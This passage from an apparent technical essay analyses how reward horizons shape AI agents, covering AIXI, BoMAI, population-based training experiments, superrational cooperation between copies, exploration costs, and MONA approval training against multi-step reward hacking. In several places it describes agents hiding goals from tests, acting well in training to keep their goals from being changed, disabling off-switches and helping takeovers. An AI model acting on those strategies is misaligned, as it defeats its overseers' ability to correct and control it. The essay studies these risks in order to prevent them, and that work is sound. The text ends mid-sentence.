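The best remedy is to count rewards instead of waiting for a signal. AIXI's formula sums rewards up to a fixed step, m, and nothing the agent does in the world can extend the sum past m. BoMAI's episodes also have a fixed number of steps. Counting removes the benefit of breaking a clock, but it doesn't remove errors about where the counted rewards come from, such as BoMAI's memory-cell problem.

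A fixed number of steps can still cover a variable amount of time. If each step lasts until somebody replies, an agent with ten steps left could ask ten questions that each take a week to answer, and so pursue a ten-week plan. With BoMAI, the extra time passes inside the sealed room. With other agents, designers would also have to limit how long each step lasts.

A trained agent has no formula for where the period ends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one, which need not match a single conversation. If a model is rewarded separately for checking its work, the checking is a separate episode. Several conversations that contribute to one reward belong to the same episode. A model that regards its whole deployment as one episode has far more time for a takeover than its designers may have intended.

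### Selection across episodes

Training can also favour investment in the future even when each update considers only the immediate reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration. The "shift" is a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its own later data. For example, a recommender could improve its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner would not respond to it, even with unlimited training.

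Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The agent doesn't observe that action, and its reward is as follows:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return only if γ is above one half. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, although it then receives −1/2 per step instead of the 0 it would receive by always cooperating.

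Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with a simple method that makes an action more likely if it earned a high reward, with γ set to 0. These agents learned to defect, as intended. They then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and, every T steps, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With the outer loop, many agents learned to cooperate, although the rewards and γ were the same. Cooperation was most common when populations were large and copying was frequent.

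Cooperation appeared even at T = 1, when the outer loop compared only a single step's reward, so a longer horizon can't explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop exploits a correlation between an agent's successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the last step, so it usually earns 0, while a habitual defector usually earns −1/2. The outer loop then copies the cooperator.

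They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one starts to defect. The defector earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because it is now playing against its own earlier defection. If we continue by the same rule, both defectors soon earn −1/2 while the other three earn 0, and the outer loop replaces the defectors one at a time until all five agents cooperate again.

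Two further experiments separated the effect of a longer view from the effect of the correlation. When the outer loop maximized the total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1. The other experiment had no outer loop and used Q-learning agents, which here amounts to estimating the average reward of each action. With γ = 0, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. Those agents rarely switched actions, so each action's estimate came mostly from steps that followed the same action. Both estimates stayed around −0.07 in these ten runs, and the cooperation persisted in much longer runs.

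The Q-learning result is fragile. Krueger and colleagues had to give each agent an artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting, and start the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this set-up, the agents always learned to defect. A universal agent would not make the mistake of cooperating, because it remembers its last action and can learn that defecting earns 1/2 more whether it last cooperated or defected.

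#### Swapping environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves the learners between parallel copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates then raises the reward of whichever learner comes next in that copy. Since the outer loop compares learners, cooperating puts an agent at a disadvantage. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The exception was populations of ten with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented cooperation in all 30 Q-learning runs.

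Swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training improved recommendation accuracy but also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, so better learners were more prone to it. Krueger and colleagues attribute the failure of swapping to each copy of the environment developing its own user base, so behaviour that suits one copy may not suit the next. Swapping also depends on interchangeable environments, which makes it hard to apply to an agent in the real world, because the real world has no copies.

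*Non-myopia stories* (2023) describes a less formal version of the outer loop, in which engineers try many training set-ups and keep the ones with the best long-run results. This also selects across episodes, but the engineers compare far fewer candidates, and the essay leaves open whether this selection is enough to produce far-sighted agents.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later proposal by one of the paper's authors, suggests running the game on language models but reports no results. The test requires giving the model the goal of maximizing only the current reward. If a prompt sets this goal, cooperation might depend on the wording. Training the model on the game with γ = 0 would be more informative, and the proposal would treat continued cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. But the model might cooperate merely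 because it is imitating far-sighted people in its training data, or it might recognize the test and defect to hide its goals.

### Cooperation between copies

Krueger's agents cooperated because of how training shaped them. A more sophisticated agent might reach the same behaviour by reasoning. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode's reward should press it.

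But suppose the agent expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses the button, its predecessor presumably did too, and the agent's total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor presumably refrained, and its total is 0. Refraining therefore looks better by 9, although it can't change what the predecessor did. The essay calls this reasoning *superrationality*. An agent that reasons this way will refrain if it sees more than a 10% chance that it has such a predecessor, so even the first agent, which has no predecessor, might refrain by mistake.

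A stranger example gives the agent two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the current agent a reward of 1. DEFERENCE gives the current agent a reward of −1 and the agent from the previous episode a reward of 10. An agent that takes its own existence for granted should press STOP. However, the previous agent may be simulating the current agent to decide whether to let it exist, and the current agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If the previous agent allows only deferential successors, an agent that would press STOP will never exist, so the current agent may press DEFERENCE. The previous agent might not need a simulation if it can work out by reasoning what its successor would do.

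The rewards in this example don't justify deferring by themselves, since −1 is worse than the 0 of never existing. The agent must also gain something from existing. Suppose it receives 5 in the episode before it chooses a button. An agent that defers then gets 4 in total, while one that would stop gets 0 because the previous agent would never create it. An agent that is sure it already exists compares 4 for deferring with 6 for stopping, and presses STOP.

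The agent's *decision theory*, its rule for evaluating options, determines which comparison it makes. *Causal decision theory* evaluates each action only by what it would cause from now on, and recommends STOP. *Updateless decision theory* recommends the policy that would have been best before the agent learned that it exists. *Functional decision theory* treats the agent's choice as the result of a calculation that the previous agent's simulation also carries out. Under the assumptions above, the last two theories both recommend DEFERENCE.

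AIXI would press STOP. It starts from its actual history and compares the rewards that its world-models predict after each action. Its next action doesn't change the weights of those models, so AIXI can't treat its choice as evidence about an earlier choice. In the single-button example, it also knows from its history whether it pressed the button last time. If it counts only the current episode, it presses the button every time and earns −9 in every episode after the first. A simulation would matter to AIXI only if it expected the simulation to change the rewards it counts, which would be an ordinary incentive.

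*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that BoMAI might avoid reasoning about simulations because it plans with only its most probable world-model. A commenter replies that this doesn't help if the most probable model is one in which the agent is in a simulation.

#### Short-sighted reasons to protect the future

Uncertainty about the current step can have a similar effect without an unusual decision theory. Suppose pressing the button gives −10 to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on has a short-sighted reason not to press if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. AIXI can tell which step it is on from the length of its history, but an agent that starts each episode without memories can't.

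A far-sighted person can also pay a short-sighted agent to do long-term work. *Non-myopia stories* imagines an AI rewarded for the stamps it collects that day. Someone offers it stamps today if it can guarantee a payment tomorrow, so the AI arranges today for that payment to be made. The same offer would work on AIXI with γ = 0 if the reward directly followed the action. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that people or other AI systems trying to seize power could easily recruit such agents, because satisfying them often takes few resources. The buyer must pay within the agent's horizon, and the agent has no reason to do any work left after the last payment it counts.

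The best reply to the worry about cooperating copies, given in *Non-myopia stories*, is that short-sighted training discourages such cooperation. An agent that refrains from pressing the button gets less reward in that episode than one that presses it, so training makes refraining less likely. This protection ends when training stops, and it doesn't cover bargains that also increase reward within the episode.

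*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes designing a "dumb decision theory" that always defects against copies and never trades with them. Causal decision theory meets most of the requirements, but according to the essay, causal agents can be expected to rewrite themselves because other theories do better in many situations. An agent with γ = 0 seems unlikely to do this, since the benefits would usually come after the only reward it counts.

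Redwood Research raises a related worry about trained agents whose individual actions each pursue their own reward. In theory, reinforcement learning selects for causal reasoners, which would not reward earlier actions for helping with a takeover. But an agent that controls the reward system could reward those actions while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight tendency to return favours might be enough to make cooperation work.

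### Short-sighted training and short-sighted reasoning

Training acts on what an agent does, and only indirectly on why it does it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, rewarding an agent for one day's results could produce an agent that cares about that day or one that cares about the next century, if both would act alike during training. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this the difference between *myopic training* and *myopic cognition*, and notes that nobody has a precise account of myopic cognition.

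*Non-myopia stories* gives several reasons why training might produce the far-sighted agent. A long-term goal can be simpler, since "collect stamps" leaves out the deadline in "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight". A far-sighted agent with the wrong goal might also perform better in training than a short-sighted one. A short-sighted stamp collector that cares only about blue stamps passes up other colours and earns less reward. One that cares about blue stamps in the distant future may collect every colour for now so that training doesn't change its goal. Training could then favour far-sightedness even though each reward covers only one day.

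Training could also correct the goal, so that the agent wants stamps of every colour. The essay argues that lengthening the horizon may be the easier change, but this depends on how the agent represents its goals. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect the opposite. An agent that seeks reward only as a means to a distant goal has to keep checking that this is still the best strategy. If that reasoning never affects what it does in training, it may gradually disappear and leave an agent that simply wants reward. Redwood Research doesn't consider this reassuring. An agent with mixed goals might come to favour its long-term ones as it reflects on them, because it has less reason to preserve its short-term ones.

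#### Objectives over outputs

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that even if training produces an agent that considers only its next reward, the agent's safety also depends on what its objective is about. An objective about states of the world, such as having many stamps, gives the agent a reason to change the world. An objective about its own experience isn't much safer, since the agent might gather resources to run simulations of itself having the right experiences. Hubinger prefers an objective that is only about the agent's output and ignores what the output will cause.

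*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) formalizes this distinction. Its utility functions can be defined over states of the environment or over the agent's internal states, observations or actions. One example is a "twitch-bot" that has no sensors and values only twitching. By contrast, an agent that values an effect on the world would take over if it could do so fast enough, however short its horizon. AIXI's rewards are part of its observations, so even at γ = 0 it chooses actions for their consequences.

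We can turn any objective over the world into an objective over outputs by scoring each output on its expected effects. Hubinger accepts this and requires that the score not depend on the output's consequences. For example, an agent could score a sentence by how likely a particular person is to write it, without predicting how readers will react. "Output" must also mean the result the program mathematically defines, not the contents of a memory cell, which the agent could tamper with.

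Forecasting is one example of how hard it is to keep an agent from optimizing for the consequences of its outputs. If people act on a forecast, a forecaster that maximizes accuracy may choose a self-fulfilling one. This can happen within a single step, so a short horizon doesn't prevent it. Hubinger is less worried about such forecasts if nothing in the system chooses among them for a hidden purpose.

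A short-sighted goal can also require far-sighted behaviour. In the single-button example, the agent's goal might simply be not to press the button. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that some short-sighted objective fits any sequence of actions, so knowing that an agent is short-sighted is never enough to show that it is safe, though the essay considers such contrived goals unlikely in practice. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* still sees myopia as a useful target because deception is hard to define exactly. It may be easier to rule out a broader class of behaviour that includes deception, even if that also rules out some harmless planning.

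### What carries over to universal agents

AIXI's horizon is part of its definition, so training can't lengthen it and AIXI can't secretly reason towards some other goal. People could run several universal agents and keep the one with the best long-run results, but that would select an agent with a longer horizon without changing the short-sighted ones. AIXI also doesn't bargain with its earlier selves. However, if its designers let a physical signal end the period over which rewards count, AIXI would still prolong that period. It would also still do long-term work for anyone who rewarded it within its horizon.

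Selection across episodes and the gap between training and reasoning arise only in trained agents. Cooperation between copies requires a suitable decision theory, which designers could build in or training could produce. Designers who set γ to 0 in training therefore know which rewards each update uses, but must establish separately how far ahead the resulting agent plans.

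## What a short horizon costs in capability

Developing a drug or running a company takes many steps before it produces results. An agent that counts only the next few rewards has no reason to do such work unless somebody rewards it along the way. A short horizon therefore makes an agent less capable even when the design works as intended. How much less depends on how long the useful plans take and how much the agent still has to learn.

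### The most an agent can lose

Measuring the loss takes two discount factors. The agent chooses its actions with γ, while γ_eval expresses how much the people who use the agent care about later rewards. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a bound for the case where γ is the smaller of the two and rewards lie between 0 and R_max. If the agent knows its environment, planning with γ costs at most

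$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

The fraction is the difference between the two effective horizons. Replacing γ with γ_eval adds weight to later rewards, and the added weights sum to this difference. The replacement therefore raises the value of any plan by at most that much, and it never lowers the value because no reward is negative. So the plan that people would prefer is worth at most that much less by the agent's standard than by theirs. The agent values its own choice at least as highly as that plan, and people value the agent's choice at least as highly as the agent does.

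With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and γ_eval = 0.99, the agent could lose 90 of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees little. Even an agent with half the effective horizon people want could lose 50.

The following example comes close to the limit. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 1 for seven steps and then nothing, or nothing for seven steps and then a reward of 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.9, the first seven steps carry slightly more than half the total weight, so the agent chooses the first option. At γ_eval = 0.99, that option is worth 6.8 and the other is worth 93.2, so the agent loses 86.4 by its choice.

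In a less contrived example, an agent can receive a reward of 0.1 per step, or nothing for 50 steps and then 1 per step forever. Waiting gives a higher discounted return if γ^50 exceeds 0.1, which requires γ above about 0.955, or an effective horizon of about 22 steps. Below that, the agent chooses the 0.1 per step, a tenth of the long-run reward rate from waiting. Evaluated at γ_eval = 0.99, that choice has a return of 10, compared with 60.5 for waiting. At γ_eval = 0.999, the returns are 100 and 951.

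The loss in this example stays the same as γ rises from 0 to 0.95, then disappears by 0.96. A designer who lengthens the horizon in small steps and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that the next step won't help.

In other environments, such as sequence prediction with known probabilities, a short horizon does not reduce an agent's capability. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of an environment that limit the loss from a short horizon when the agent's model is accurate. Some of these features depend only on the rewards, and others only on how actions change the state.

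### A simulated choice between small and large rewards

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested a similar choice on the AIXIjs platform. Their agent, AIμ, is a version of AIXI that already knows its environment. It approximates the expectimax calculation by sampling possible futures. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which took six steps in a row. Taking the small reward cancelled any progress towards the large one. Each run lasted 200 steps.

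| Discount function | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Geometric, γ of 0.4 or less | 792 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | The agent switched erratically between the two plans |
| Geometric, γ of 0.6 or more | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | 792 |
| Power, β = 1.01 | 15,412 |

With geometric discounting, the far-sighted agents earned about 42 times as much reward as the short-sighted ones. An exact planner would switch from collecting small rewards to working for the large one at a γ of about 0.36. At γ = 0.4, working for the large reward is worth 10.3 and collecting small ones is worth 6.7, so the agent's approximate search must have missed the better plan. Part of the measured difference in reward therefore came from imperfect planning.

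The other two discount functions gave more unusual behaviour. Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward d steps away by 1 + κd. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take one more small reward and then start working for a large one, so it never started. Power discounting gives the reward at step t a weight of 1/t^β, so the effective horizon grows as the agent ages. That agent took small rewards for about 100 steps, alternated between small and large rewards for a while, and then worked only for the large ones.

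The discount formulas do not predict the two patterns that Lamont and colleagues attribute to them. At the first step, power discounting values the large reward at about 164 and six small rewards together at about 10. The hyperbolic formula also favours starting work immediately at every κ tested. Lamont and colleagues also report that agents became far-sighted as κ rose, although a higher κ discounts the future more steeply. The approximate search may have produced these patterns, so the geometric runs are better evidence about horizons.

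### Separating useful plans from harmful ones

The same inequality determines whether the agent will wait 50 steps and whether it will avoid a harmful detour. A horizon can therefore allow a useful plan and prevent a harmful one only if the two plans differ in length or payoff.

Suppose the useful plan is the ten-step detour that doubles the agent's reward per step. This detour is worth taking at effective horizons above 15 steps. The table compares it with four harmful plans that also bring no reward until they are complete.

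| Harmful plan | Effective horizon above which it pays | Horizons that allow only the useful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, doubles income | 145 steps | 15 to 145 steps |
| 100 steps, multiplies income by 10 | 44 steps | 15 to 44 steps |
| 20 steps, multiplies income by 10 | 9 steps | None |
| 5 steps, doubles income | 8 steps | None |

The 20-step plan takes twice as long as the useful one but becomes worthwhile at a shorter horizon because it raises income much more. In general, a plan that takes k steps and multiplies income by g is worthwhile only if the effective horizon is at least roughly k divided by the natural logarithm of g. A harmful plan that multiplies income by ten must therefore take more than 3.3 times as long as a useful plan that doubles it. Otherwise, no discount factor will make the agent choose the useful plan and reject the harmful one.

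A fixed lifetime separates useful plans from harmful ones somewhat better than discounting does, because it rules out slow plans however much reward they would bring. With 21 or 22 steps left and no discounting, the agent would carry out the useful 10-step plan but not the harmful 20-step one.

Either method works best when people want quick results and the agent could do harm only slowly. In the most ambitious tasks, the results take longer than the harm. A horizon long enough for ten years of work on a new drug is also long enough for a takeover that needs one month. The designer then has to prevent the takeover in some other way or give up the drug.

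### Paying for information

Exploration can require an agent to give up immediate reward for information that helps it get more reward later. An agent with γ = 0 never makes this trade, because it counts only the immediate reward and could use the information only after receiving it.

We can calculate how much longer-horizon agents would pay. Suppose a slot machine pays 1 or 0, and the agent initially considers every probability of winning equally likely. Instead of playing, it could take a sure reward of λ at every step. The machine's *Gittins index* is the λ at which the agent is indifferent between the two. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, calculates it from the equation

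$$V(s,n)=\max\Big\{\frac{s}{n}-\lambda+\gamma\Big[\frac{s}{n}V(s{+}1,n{+}1)+\Big(1-\frac{s}{n}\Big)V(s,n{+}1)\Big],\;0\Big\}$$

n is the number of plays and s the number of wins, and an untried machine starts with one imaginary win in two imaginary plays. V is the advantage of playing over taking the sure reward, and the index is the smallest λ for which V is zero. The square bracket contains the value of continuing to play after a win or a loss, so it includes everything the agent gains by learning. At γ = 0 the bracket disappears, and the index equals the estimated chance of winning.

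| Discount factor γ | Index of an untried machine | Part of the index due to learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

The value at γ = 0.9 comes from Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, and the value at γ = 0.99 from *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015). Solving the equation at γ = 0.5 gives 0.559. An agent with γ = 0.99 would leave a machine it knows pays 86% of the time to try one it expects to pay 50% of the time, because it can soon go back if the new machine is bad and will benefit for a long time if it is better. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, cite a proof that the index never falls as γ rises.

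With several independent machines and geometric discounting, the best strategy is always to play the machine with the highest index. The horizon can determine which of two medical treatments a patient receives. Suppose the first treatment has succeeded once and failed twice, and the second has succeeded five times and failed five times. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record gives estimated success rates of 40% and 50%. At γ = 0.9, the indices are 0.52 and 0.56, so the agent chooses the second treatment. At γ = 0.99, they are 0.67 and 0.65, so it chooses the first, which has a lower estimated success rate but has been tried less often.

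An agent with a fixed lifetime has less reason to explore as the end approaches. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* gives a similar index for undiscounted trials with a limited number of patients. For an untried treatment, this index is 0.86 with 80 patients left, 0.81 with 40 left and 0.50 with one left. The rule that uses this index is only approximately optimal, but its choice changes in the same way. In the example above, it selects the less tested treatment with 80 patients left and narrowly selects the other with 40 left.

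The loss from never exploring depends on how much there is to discover. Suppose an agent with γ = 0 has one machine known to pay 60% of the time and one untried machine. It always plays the first, although the better of the two pays 68% of the time on average. With nine untried machines, the agent still gets paid 60% of the time, but the best of the ten machines pays about 90% of the time on average.

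A long horizon doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the best machine either. Chakravorty and Mahajan report that a player following the Gittins strategy eventually settles on one machine forever, which may not be the best one. The player stops testing the alternatives once it expects testing to lose more reward than it gains. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) analyses machines with normally distributed rewards. As γ approaches 1, the index of such a machine approaches the highest average reward that is still plausible given the evidence.

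### Learning without paying

A short-sighted agent can still use information it gets without giving up any reward. If somebody else tests the nine machines and shows the results to an agent with γ = 0, the agent immediately switches to the best one.

Hutter shows that a short horizon can work well in sequence prediction, where the agent learns the right answer whatever it guesses. A version of AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, but learns from its whole history, makes a finite number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate. Each mistake rules out at least one program that is at most about as long as the shortest correct one. If the shortest correct program is K bits long, the agent therefore makes at most 2^K mistakes, up to a constant factor, or about a thousand for a 10-bit program. Hutter adds that a one-step horizon is definitely not enough for more complicated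 problems.

BoMAI learns from all past episodes, so it gains some information without giving up reward. It leaves exploration to its human mentor, and this can reduce reward because the mentor's episodes may earn less than BoMAI's own would have.

### What long-run optimality requires

The usual standard of learning for universal agents is asymptotic optimality, which means near-best performance in the long run as measured by the agent's own discount function. An agent with γ = 0 meets this standard by learning to get the best next reward, even if it passes up a much larger reward two steps away. The guarantee therefore covers what the agent loses through ignorance, but not what people lose because its horizon is shorter than theirs.

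According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in general, but two related agents, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, are. Both use the effective horizon to decide how long to follow a plan. An exploratory plan that ends too early can miss the rewards that would have shown whether it was good.

Asymptotic optimality can be strong or weak. A *strongly* asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, whereas a *weakly* optimal one may keep exploring, but less and less often. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that, for the class of all deterministic computable environments, weakly optimal agents exist for some discount functions, including geometric ones, but not for others. None of these agents is computable, and no strongly optimal agent exists for any reasonable discount function.

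*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) nevertheless presents an agent, Inq, that is strongly optimal in all computable environments. The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply to Inq because it covers only agents that don't randomize, and Inq explores at random moments. The proof of Inq's optimality requires a bounded horizon. The paper tentatively suggests that no agent with an unbounded horizon could achieve the same, because its horizon might grow faster than its knowledge of long-term consequences.

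A growing horizon helps in simpler environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers finite Markov decision processes without traps, where the agent can explore everything to a given level of confidence in a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, those steps account for a vanishing share of the total weight given to rewards. An agent that plans with a weighted mixture of hypotheses, as AIXI does, becomes strongly optimal in this class if its horizon keeps growing. If its horizon is bounded, it may never test a false belief that exploring would be disastrous.

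The two results differ because a finite environment contains a limited amount to learn, so learning takes up a smaller share of a longer horizon. But in the class of all computable environments, there may always be slower processes that the agent has not yet had time to observe, and more of them matter as the horizon grows.

### When a shorter horizon improves performance

So far, a longer horizon has not hurt the agent's performance as long as the agent shared people's concern for the future. It can hurt performance if the agent plans with an inaccurate model. A small error in a predicted probability can compound over many steps, so a long plan may depend on a route to reward that exists only in the model.

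Jiang and colleagues study agents that estimate how actions change the state, then plan as if the estimates were correct. They explain the advantage of a short horizon by counting policies, which are rules that assign an action to each state. If the rewards are fixed and there are no ties, the same policy is optimal at γ = 0 whatever the estimates are. Raising γ can only add to the set of policies that some estimate would make optimal. With 10 states and 2 actions, the set grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as γ rises. A short horizon thus leaves fewer ways to fit noise in the data, much as a straight line fits less noise than a complicated curve.

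Their bound on the loss is the difference between the horizons plus a term that grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data, so an intermediate γ usually gives the lowest bound. The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose for choosing a horizon. For example, take 10 states, 2 actions, γ_eval = 0.99 and an agent that has observed every action in every state 100,000 times. At 95% confidence, the bound is lowest at a γ near 0.965, where it is still about 85, and the maximum possible loss is 100.

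In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 records of random behaviour, each ten steps long. They evaluated the agent at γ_eval = 0.99, but the best γ for planning was on average no higher than about 0.65. That corresponds to an effective horizon of about three steps or less, compared with 100 for the evaluation. In almost all the environments, the best γ tended to rise with the amount of data.

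These random environments also favour short horizons because an agent gains little from long preparation. Each action leads at random to one of five states, and most states offer some reasonable reward. In the 50-step example, by contrast, an agent with γ = 0.65 would fail however good its model was, because it would not wait more than five steps to multiply its income by ten.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when a program plans with an accurate model but limited computing time. On RockSample, a standard planning problem, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward. The best depth increased as they raised the number of simulated futures from 5,000 to 100,000.

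*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that more random exploration and simpler policies can help in the same way as a lower γ, but that too much or too little of either reduces performance. Random actions may work partly by making the distant future harder to predict, so that it affects the plan less. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) lets the agent plan further ahead in states where its model is more accurate, and this agent learned more efficiently than those using the comparison methods. In *POMRL* (2022), an agent that uses experience from related tasks can benefit from planning further ahead, because it starts each new task with a better model.

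Recent systems show the same trade-off. In *HaM-World* (2026), a planner with a learned model did best on each of four control tasks when it looked 6 to 14 steps ahead. Looking 20 steps ahead instead of its usual 6 lowered its return on three of the tasks by 8.8% to 85.8%. The longer search also took about three to five times as long. The planner replans after every real observation, so it can correct its errors before they accumulate.

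A short horizon improves performance most when the agent's model is poor, and this advantage shrinks as the agent learns. A developer who shortens the horizon only to improve performance will therefore want to lengthen it again as the model improves, which is also when the agent becomes better at finding harmful plans.

AIXI has less to gain from a shorter planning horizon because it averages over its world-models instead of treating one estimate as the truth. If its weights reflect its real uncertainty, planning with γ_eval already gives the highest expected value under γ_eval. BoMAI plans with only its most probable world-model, so it is closer to the agents in these experiments.

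### Where more patience stops mattering

In a finite Markov decision process, the best policy stops changing once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. There are finitely many policies, and the value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of any two are either always equal or equal at only finitely many discount factors. The ranking of the policies therefore stops changing above some γ, and a policy that is optimal from there up to γ = 1 is called *Blackwell optimal*. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) credits Grand-Clément and Petrik with a proof that the learned policy can't be improved beyond a certain planning horizon.

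In the 50-step example, the agent's choice changes for the last time as γ rises past about 0.955. An agent with γ = 0.96 makes the same choice as one with γ = 0.9999, so the higher γ adds no capability. But the last change can come at a γ very close to 1, for example when a long detour raises income only slightly.

A similar limit appears in applied planning. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) looks for the shortest planning window beyond which knowing more about the future no longer increases a battery's profit. A longer window is merely redundant when the planner has perfect information.

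A designer who uses such a limit to avoid giving an agent a longer horizon than its task requires may still set the horizon too long, because the Blackwell threshold depends on every plan available in the environment, including the harmful ones. If the useful plan becomes worthwhile above an effective horizon of 15 steps and the harmful one above 145, the threshold is at least 145. The designer needs a horizon between 15 and 145 steps, and to choose one has to know which plan causes each change in the agent's behaviour.

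Extra patience above the threshold can also be dangerous, because the designer's model of the environment may be incomplete. Agents with γ = 0.96 and γ = 0.9999 act alike as long as the model is right. But if an unexpected chance to disable the off-switch appears, the agent with γ = 0.9999 may give up far more reward to take it.

Universal agents may have no such threshold, because their environments can be infinite. In Hutter's example of the lazy immortal agent, the best plan keeps changing as the agent's lifetime grows.

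## Using an overseer's foresight to recover lost capability

An agent that counts only its next reward won't wait 50 steps for a tenfold increase in reward, but it will take the first step towards that increase if somebody rewards the step itself. An *overseer*, meaning whoever or whatever assigns the rewards, could judge how useful each action is likely to be later and reward it immediately. The agent's behaviour would then serve long-term ends even though its objective remained short-term.

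Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They designed it to counter *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy of two or more steps, where no single step would be enough.

### Reward plus approval

In state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximizes the current reward plus the expected discounted sum of later ones:

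$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA replaces the sum with a single number from the overseer:

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and the *approval* r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The first formula includes the future rewards the agent will actually receive, however it obtains them, while the second accounts for the future only through the overseer's approval of the action.

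If the approval equals the expected future return under the best policy, the two formulas rank actions identically. Farquhar and colleagues use this fact to prove that a MONA agent with ideal approval is optimal for the original task. In the 50-step example, at a discount factor of 0.99, starting to wait now is worth 60.5, while collecting 0.1 once more and starting a step later is worth just under 60. An overseer who includes these future values in the approval gets an agent with γ = 0 to start waiting. But the margin is less than 1%, so small errors in the two estimates could make the agent put off the wait, perhaps at every step. Comparing the two actions directly is easier for the overseer, because most of the uncertainty about the distant future affects both equally.

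The overseer does not need to know the best policy. Suppose the overseer's approval of an action is the return a human expert would get by taking over after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert from every state, whereas an agent that copies the expert perfectly can only match the expert.

But this improvement extends only one step beyond what the expert would do. If the expert would always collect the 0.1, then waiting one step and handing over to the expert gains nothing, so the agent never starts to wait. An overseer who kept updating the estimates from the improved agent's results would approve the whole wait after 50 rounds. But this is how ordinary reinforcement learning works, and the overseer would come to approve profitable hacks in the same way.

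### The dispute over myopic training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues credit his critique as a source of one of their reservations. The dispute is partly about the method's practical drawbacks and partly about whether it makes agents any safer.

Training by approval shifts the burden of foresight from the agent to the overseer. In ordinary training of a Go program, people only need a rule that recognizes a win, and the learning algorithm works out which moves led to it. With approval, the overseer has to grade each move when the program plays it. If the overseer must understand every advantage of a move before the agent can learn to play it, developers who use approval may fall behind those who reward wins.

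The usual reply is that somebody has to predict long-run effects anyway, because nobody can wait a century to find out whether an action deserved its reward. If designers don't trust the agent to predict these effects, they must do it themselves, perhaps with help from other AI systems. This reply is convincing for plans that take decades, but much weaker for tasks that produce results within an hour, where ordinary training can base the reward on what actually happened.

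The objection about safety starts from an equivalence. For any approval function A, we can write down a reward function that makes a far-sighted agent behave exactly like the myopic one:

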